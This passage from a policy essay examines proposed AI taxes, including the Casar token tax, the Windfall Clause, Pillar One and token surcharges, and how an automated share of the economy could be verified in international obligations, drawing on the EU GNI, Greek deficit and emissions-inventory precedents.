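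The most developed proposal is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Those rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and increase as it rises above that. According to the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* page on the legislation tracker PRIA, the rates follow U-4, a broader measure of unemployment that includes people who have given up looking because they think there are no jobs for them. This measure would count some of the withdrawal from work that the headline rate misses. The money would pay for public jobs in areas such as child care and construction. The bill has not left committee, so its sponsors will have to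 reintroduce it when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

A flat charge per token would be easy to avoid, because each company decides how to divide text into tokens and could switch to fewer, longer ones. The bill instead taxes the tokens' value, but that value falls when prices fall. If the price of AI dropped by 90 percent while use grew fivefold, the tax would raise half as much even though AI was doing more work.

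Electricity is simpler to meter. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on large data centers, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Such a tax would also fall on data centers that store photos or stream films, and it would not cover AI that runs abroad.

None of these bases distinguishes automation from augmentation. A token that helps a nurse write a letter costs the same as one that settles a billing complaint without a person. Rep. Casar's office says the tax would save jobs by helping to cancel out the tax break companies get when they automate (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026), but the starting rates are too low to offset much of it. Suppose a call center replaces $10 million of wages with $1 million of AI services. It saves about $765,000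 in employer payroll tax, while a 3 percent tax on the AI services adds $30,000 to its costs, even if the AI company passes all of it on.

The tax is therefore better suited to raising money than to protecting jobs. Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings doubt it would do either well. They expect a tax on AI to slow adoption without raising enough to reduce the national debt much, and would prefer to reform how all capital is taxed. That would tax the profits of companies that use AI as well as those that sell it, and officials wouldn't have to define AI.

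The bill still requires attribution for open-weight models, which a company can run without buying tokens. A company that uses one pays the tax if it does so "to reduce workforce costs". A bank could say that its model improves customer service and that it cut staff because customers had moved to its app. Taxing the chips or rented computing that the model runs on would avoid this dispute, but a hospital that uses the same chips to study cancer scans would also have to pay.

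## Using an indicator in international obligations

A government that taxes AI at home can settle disputes about definitions through its own tax office and courts. When an international obligation depends on a statistic, each country usually compiles its own figure, has a reason to skew it, and may withhold the underlying records. The figure must therefore meet the tests for a domestic trigger and also be one that other countries can check.

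Countries that share figures only to learn from each other lose little if a figure is wrong. If the figures decide who pays whom, payers gain from a low number and recipients from a high one. If a limit or duty begins at a threshold, a country just above it can escape the obligation entirely by making a small change that lowers its figure.

Suppose a treaty made each country pay 0.01 percent of its GDP for every 1 percent of its workers in occupations exposed to AI. The exposure indices that Mouchel and colleagues compared put between 23 and 53 percent of US workers in such occupations. With the same range, a country with a GDP of $1 trillion could owe anywhere from $2.3 billion to $5.3 billion a year, depending on the index, even if nobody falsified a rating. If the duty to pay began at 40 percent, the finance ministry could avoid it by choosing an index that put the country below that threshold.

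### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), the best-known plan for sharing AI's gains around the world, proposes that AI companies, rather than states, commit to donating part of any extremely large profits. Companies would sign before they had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The amount each company owed would depend on its profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of all countries.

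| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in a year when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes 1 percent of the $2.4 trillion in the second bracket and 20 percent of the $2.3 trillion in the third. The total is about $488 billion, roughly a tenth of its profit.

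The formula counts all of a company's profits, whether or not they come from AI, and does not measure automation. Saudi Aramco, the oil company, earned about $161 billion in 2022, or 0.16 percent of world output, which would have put it in the 1 percent bracket. A company whose AI took over millions of jobs would owe nothing if competition kept its prices close to its costs.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could avoid paying through contractual loopholes or strategic accounting. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, adds that companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits and put off reaching a threshold indefinitely. The clause's main advantage is that it needs only individual companies' consent and can still send money across borders, which national taxes seldom do.

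### Sharing profits among countries

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) suggests that governments could instead tax AI-driven profits and spend more on foreign aid, or that companies and leading AI countries could pay into a global fund. The fund could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Dividends are easy to verify, but companies decide how much to pay.

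Foreign aid already has an international target, 0.7 percent of gross national income. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. The OECD publishes every donor's figure, so anyone can see which governments miss the target, but those governments face no penalty.

Some proposals would offer countries a share of AI's benefits for joining a safety treaty. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes an international research body that would distribute the benefits "equitably" among its member states. A country's claim would depend on membership, not on how much of its work AI had automated.

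The most detailed rules for dividing profits come from tax negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026) explains that under existing treaties, a country can generally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there. An AI company can sell to millions of people in a country without opening an office there.

An OECD plan called Pillar One would change this for the largest multinationals. It would let the countries where a company's customers are located tax a quarter of its profits above 10 percent of revenue. If an AI company made a profit of $20 billion on revenue of $50 billion, $15 billion would be above that threshold, and its customers' countries could tax $3.75 billion of it. A country that accounted for a tenth of the revenue could tax $375 million of profit. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate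 Tax For the Age of AI* proposes raising the share from a quarter to as much as half, but acknowledges that Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of US objections.

Countries are also negotiating a tax treaty at the United Nations. A draft section dated May 5, 2026 would let them tax technology companies based on where their users are, according to Bloomberg's *UN Draft Treaty Would Expand Nations’ Rights to Tax Tech Giants* (2026). The section covers cloud computing, which could include a good deal of AI.

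*The last chance* (Tax Justice Network, 2026) proposes that countries divide multinationals' global profits according to where the companies' workers and sales are. This would work badly for a country whose workers are replaced by AI. Suppose the Philippines has 20 percent of a company's workers and 2 percent of its sales, and the formula weights the two equally. The Philippines can then tax 11 percent of the profits. If software replaces all of those workers, its share drops to 1 percent, even though the company may be earning more.

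### Levies that come closer to automation

Yelizarova also suggests that AI companies could require large customers to pay into a global fund if they "automate away significant portions of their workforce". Of the international proposals, this is the closest to a duty that depends on automation, but the essay includes no measure of automation.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure for a levy that a national government could charge. The measure would split the value of each piece of work among people, AI, robots, data and other capital. The levy would apply to the part due to AI and robots, after deducting costs such as electricity and computing. Firms that replaced workers would pay a higher rate than firms that used AI to help workers.

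One proposed method for the split is the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. Suppose a translator alone would produce $60 of value, AI alone would produce $20, and together they would produce $100. AI adds $20 if it joins first and $40 if it joins second, so its share is the average, $30.

Nobody observes the $60 or the $20, because the translator and the AI worked together. If a tax inspector decided that AI alone could have produced $60, AI's share would rise to $50. An inspector from another country would be even less able to settle the question. The levy would also apply to value that AI adds while helping someone, so its base is broader than automation.

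In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) prefer a percentage surcharge on what customers pay for tokens. The country where people use the AI would receive the money, wherever the model runs. They rate a token tax as easy to audit and a levy on layoffs caused by automation as hard to audit.

Companies could still misreport the number of tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check it. If that check failed, the company would be taxed on a typical number of tokens for that kind of model, and auditors could inspect the model's internal workings as a last resort. The check is weaker when one company both develops the model and owns the cloud, as Google does. Customers' bills would help, because a company that charges by the token would lose revenue if it understated the count on them to match a false tax return.

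The token tax would be a poor measure of automation because Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses buy as an input, to avoid discouraging investment. The tax would apply to a student who paid for AI help with an essay but not to a bank that replaced its call center with a chatbot.

None of these proposals ties what a country owes or receives to its automated share. Most use profits or sales, which companies already have to report.

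### Payments based on national income

The European Union's largest source of revenue is a contribution based on each member's gross national income (GNI), which is GDP plus net income from abroad. EU law defines GNI in detail, and each member pays roughly the same percentage of its GNI. Governments describe their sources and methods to Eurostat, which checks them. If Eurostat doubts part of an estimate, it can enter a reservation that keeps the figure open to correction after the usual four-year limit.

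Corrections can cause a political crisis even when the statisticians are right. In October 2014, revised estimates of GNI for earlier years left the United Kingdom with an extra bill of about €2.1 billion. Prime Minister David Cameron refused to pay by the deadline, and EU governments agreed to let countries spread such payments over a longer period.

A correct figure can still mislead, as Ireland's GDP did in 2015. It rose by about a quarter, largely because multinationals moved intellectual property and other assets there. Gross national income (GNI), the base for Ireland's EU contribution, also rose steeply, although Irish households had not become a quarter richer. The Irish statistical office now publishes a modified version of GNI that removes some of these effects. An AI company could distort the figures in the same way by moving ownership of its models to another country.

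The United Nations also uses national income to divide its regular budget. It averages several years of GNI, reduces the shares of poor and indebted countries, and keeps every country's share between 0.001 and 22 percent. A committee of experts advises on the shares, but the UN relies mainly on figures that governments supply. The General Assembly normally fixes the shares for three years, so a revision to the income figures affects later shares and doesn't produce a bill for past years.

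The UN's rules on contributions are simple and fairly stable, but they don't ensure payment. The United States, the largest contributor, also has the largest arrears. A country can lose its vote in the General Assembly if it owes two years of contributions, which gives even a reluctant country a reason to pay part of what it owes.

National income would also reflect some of the gains from AI without anyone having to measure AI. If AI raised a country's income relative to other countries, the share of the UN budget it pays would rise. The exception is the United States, which already pays the maximum share and is home to several of the leading AI companies.

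### Greece's deficit

EU rules limit a government's annual deficit to 3 percent of GDP and its debt to 60 percent. National authorities report the figures to Eurostat, which can publish doubts about them or change them. But for years Eurostat had little power to inspect the underlying accounts.

In 2004, revised figures showed that Greece's deficit had been above the limit when the country qualified for the euro. The European Commission then asked for stronger audit powers, but member governments refused. In October 2009, a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be about 12.5 percent of GDP, not the 3.7 percent that its predecessor had reported in the spring. The final figure was above 15 percent.

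Governments gave Eurostat wider access to public accounts in 2010, and the EU later introduced fines for euro countries that misreport their debt or deficit. In 2015 it fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending.

Better rules did not fully protect the people who applied them. Andreas Georgiou, who took over Greece's statistical office in 2010 and corrected the reported deficit, was prosecuted there for years even though Eurostat accepted his figures. In 2017 a court convicted him of breach of duty for publishing them without his board's approval. A statistician who reported a high automated share could face similar pressure if the figure cost the country billions.

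### Greenhouse gas inventories

Emissions reporting is closer to what an automated share would need, because governments estimate most emissions instead of measuring them. They multiply the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, the amount of gas each tonne releases. International guidelines define the categories and methods. When a method changes, governments recalculate earlier years so that the change doesn't look like a rise or fall in emissions.

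Under the Kyoto Protocol, teams of experts from other countries reviewed rich countries' greenhouse gas inventories every year. If a government failed to correct a problem, the reviewers could substitute their own cautious estimate. In 2008 the protocol's compliance committee suspended Greece from emissions trading for several months because its system for compiling the inventory did not meet the rules.

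The Paris Agreement covers far more countries, but its review is less strict. Experts can identify errors and recommend improvements, but they cannot punish a government. Official inventories still contain known errors. Aircraft and satellite measurements have repeatedly found more methane from oil and gas fields than the inventories reported. National totals also leave out emissions from international shipping and aviation, and a country can lower its total by importing steel instead of making it.

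### Checking an automated share

A treaty on automation could use several of these rules. Countries could agree on one task list and one base year, and recalculate the whole series whenever the list changed. Statisticians from other countries could visit a random sample of firms and repeat the survey. Reservations could keep doubtful figures open to correction, and the treaty could limit how far back a correction could change what a country owes.

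The hours of work that AI has replaced would be hard to check. Coal use at a power station can be checked against invoices, customs records and smoke. But if software has settled a firm's billing complaints since 2024, there is no record of the hours people would have spent on them in 2030. The firm can report how many hours the work took in the base year, but a foreign reviewer has little to compare that figure with.

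For emissions reporting, a government can usually collect data on the fuel burned in its territory, but many of the records of how Kenyans use AI belong to companies in the United States. Without those companies' help, neither Kenya nor its treaty partners could verify Kenya's figure. If rich countries owed payments that rose with automation, the US government would owe large payments and also have legal authority over the companies that held much of the evidence.

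A treaty could require AI companies to send the usage tables described earlier to every member's statistical office. Countries could also compare what sellers and buyers report, as they do with trade. If US companies reported $5 billion of AI sales to France and French firms reported buying $2 billion, somebody would have to explain the gap. It might have an innocent cause, such as sales through a subsidiary in a third country.

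Even accurate records of AI use would not show where the gains went. Google pays over 80 percent of its corporate taxes in the United States, where it earns less than half of its revenue, according to Windfall Trust. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that countries behind the technological frontier may lose part of their income from capital and AI to other countries. This can make a country's incomes more equal while leaving it poorer, so a fund that used inequality to identify countries in need could overlook it.

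### Revenue and computing capacity

Treaty negotiators could choose a number that is further from automation but easier to verify.

| Measure | How other countries could check it | What it fails to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Automated share | Repeat surveys of firms and compare usage records | Who receives the gains, and whether workers lose jobs |
| Company profits | Audited accounts and tax returns | Automation that earns little profit, and profits booked elsewhere |
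| AI revenue | Audited accounts and customers' purchases | Free and open-weight models, AI that firms build for themselves, and falling prices |
| Computing capacity | Chip sales, electricity use and inspections of data centers | What the chips do, and for users in which country |

Revenue is probably the best of these indicators for setting payments. It is harder to hide than profits, and a company that spends everything it earns on new data centers still reports revenue. Revenue shows who can pay, but it doesn't show which countries have lost work, because the customer and the displaced workers may be in different countries. For example, a New York bank may use software that replaces a call center in Manila.

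Computing capacity is better suited to limits and duties that begin at a threshold, because inspectors can count chips and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes reports on data center use and an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must already notify the European Commission about a general-purpose model if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations.

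These rules are meant for dangerous models, and a computing limit would be a poor way to control automation. A country with cheap electricity might run AI for many neighboring countries while most of its own people worked without it, and those neighbors could automate a lot of work without having data centers.

Verification also works only if states agree to it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, discusses persuading them by offering members a share of AI resources and technology, and by requiring certified states to restrict AI trade with uncertified ones. Both would be easier to justify for a rule about chips, which inspectors can count, than for a rule based on an estimate of automation, which a government could reasonably dispute.

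### Shared monitoring in Europe

A more modest option is for countries to collect the same figures and publish them without attaching any payment or limit. In June 2026, two think tanks, the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute, brought economists, civil servants and civil society groups together in Brussels to discuss what the EU should monitor. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, report that participants gave four indicators the highest priority:

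- changes in vacancies for junior jobs
- AI exposure and adoption in each occupation
- changes in the structure of firms that AI has caused
- labor's share of GDP

None of these indicators measures the automated share of the economy, and the third requires attribution to AI. Participants acknowledged that the indicators differ greatly in reliability and in how well they can be used to identify AI as a cause. Using them together would still help. If junior vacancies fell only in occupations where AI use was rising, officials would know where to look more closely, whereas a fall across all occupations would more likely reflect a general hiring slump.

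Goodger and Wierzbicka want a permanent EU body to do this work within the European Commission's directorate for employment, publishing live dashboards instead of occasional reports. *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026) describes programs that some member states already have, including Germany's AI Observatory and France's LaborIA. An EU body could get these programs to use the same questions and definitions, which would make a measured difference between Germany and France more likely to be real.

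Their model is Britain's AI Economics Institute, which the government announced in June 2026. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), more than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to collaborate.

The British arrangement with the AI companies is a statement of collaboration and does not legally require them to hand over data. Goodger and Wierzbicka call for obligations that would give researchers access, because AI companies benefit when people assume that AI at work is inevitable. The EU could write such a duty into its own law without waiting for a global treaty. A government that later found an error in its figures could correct them without requiring payment from another country.
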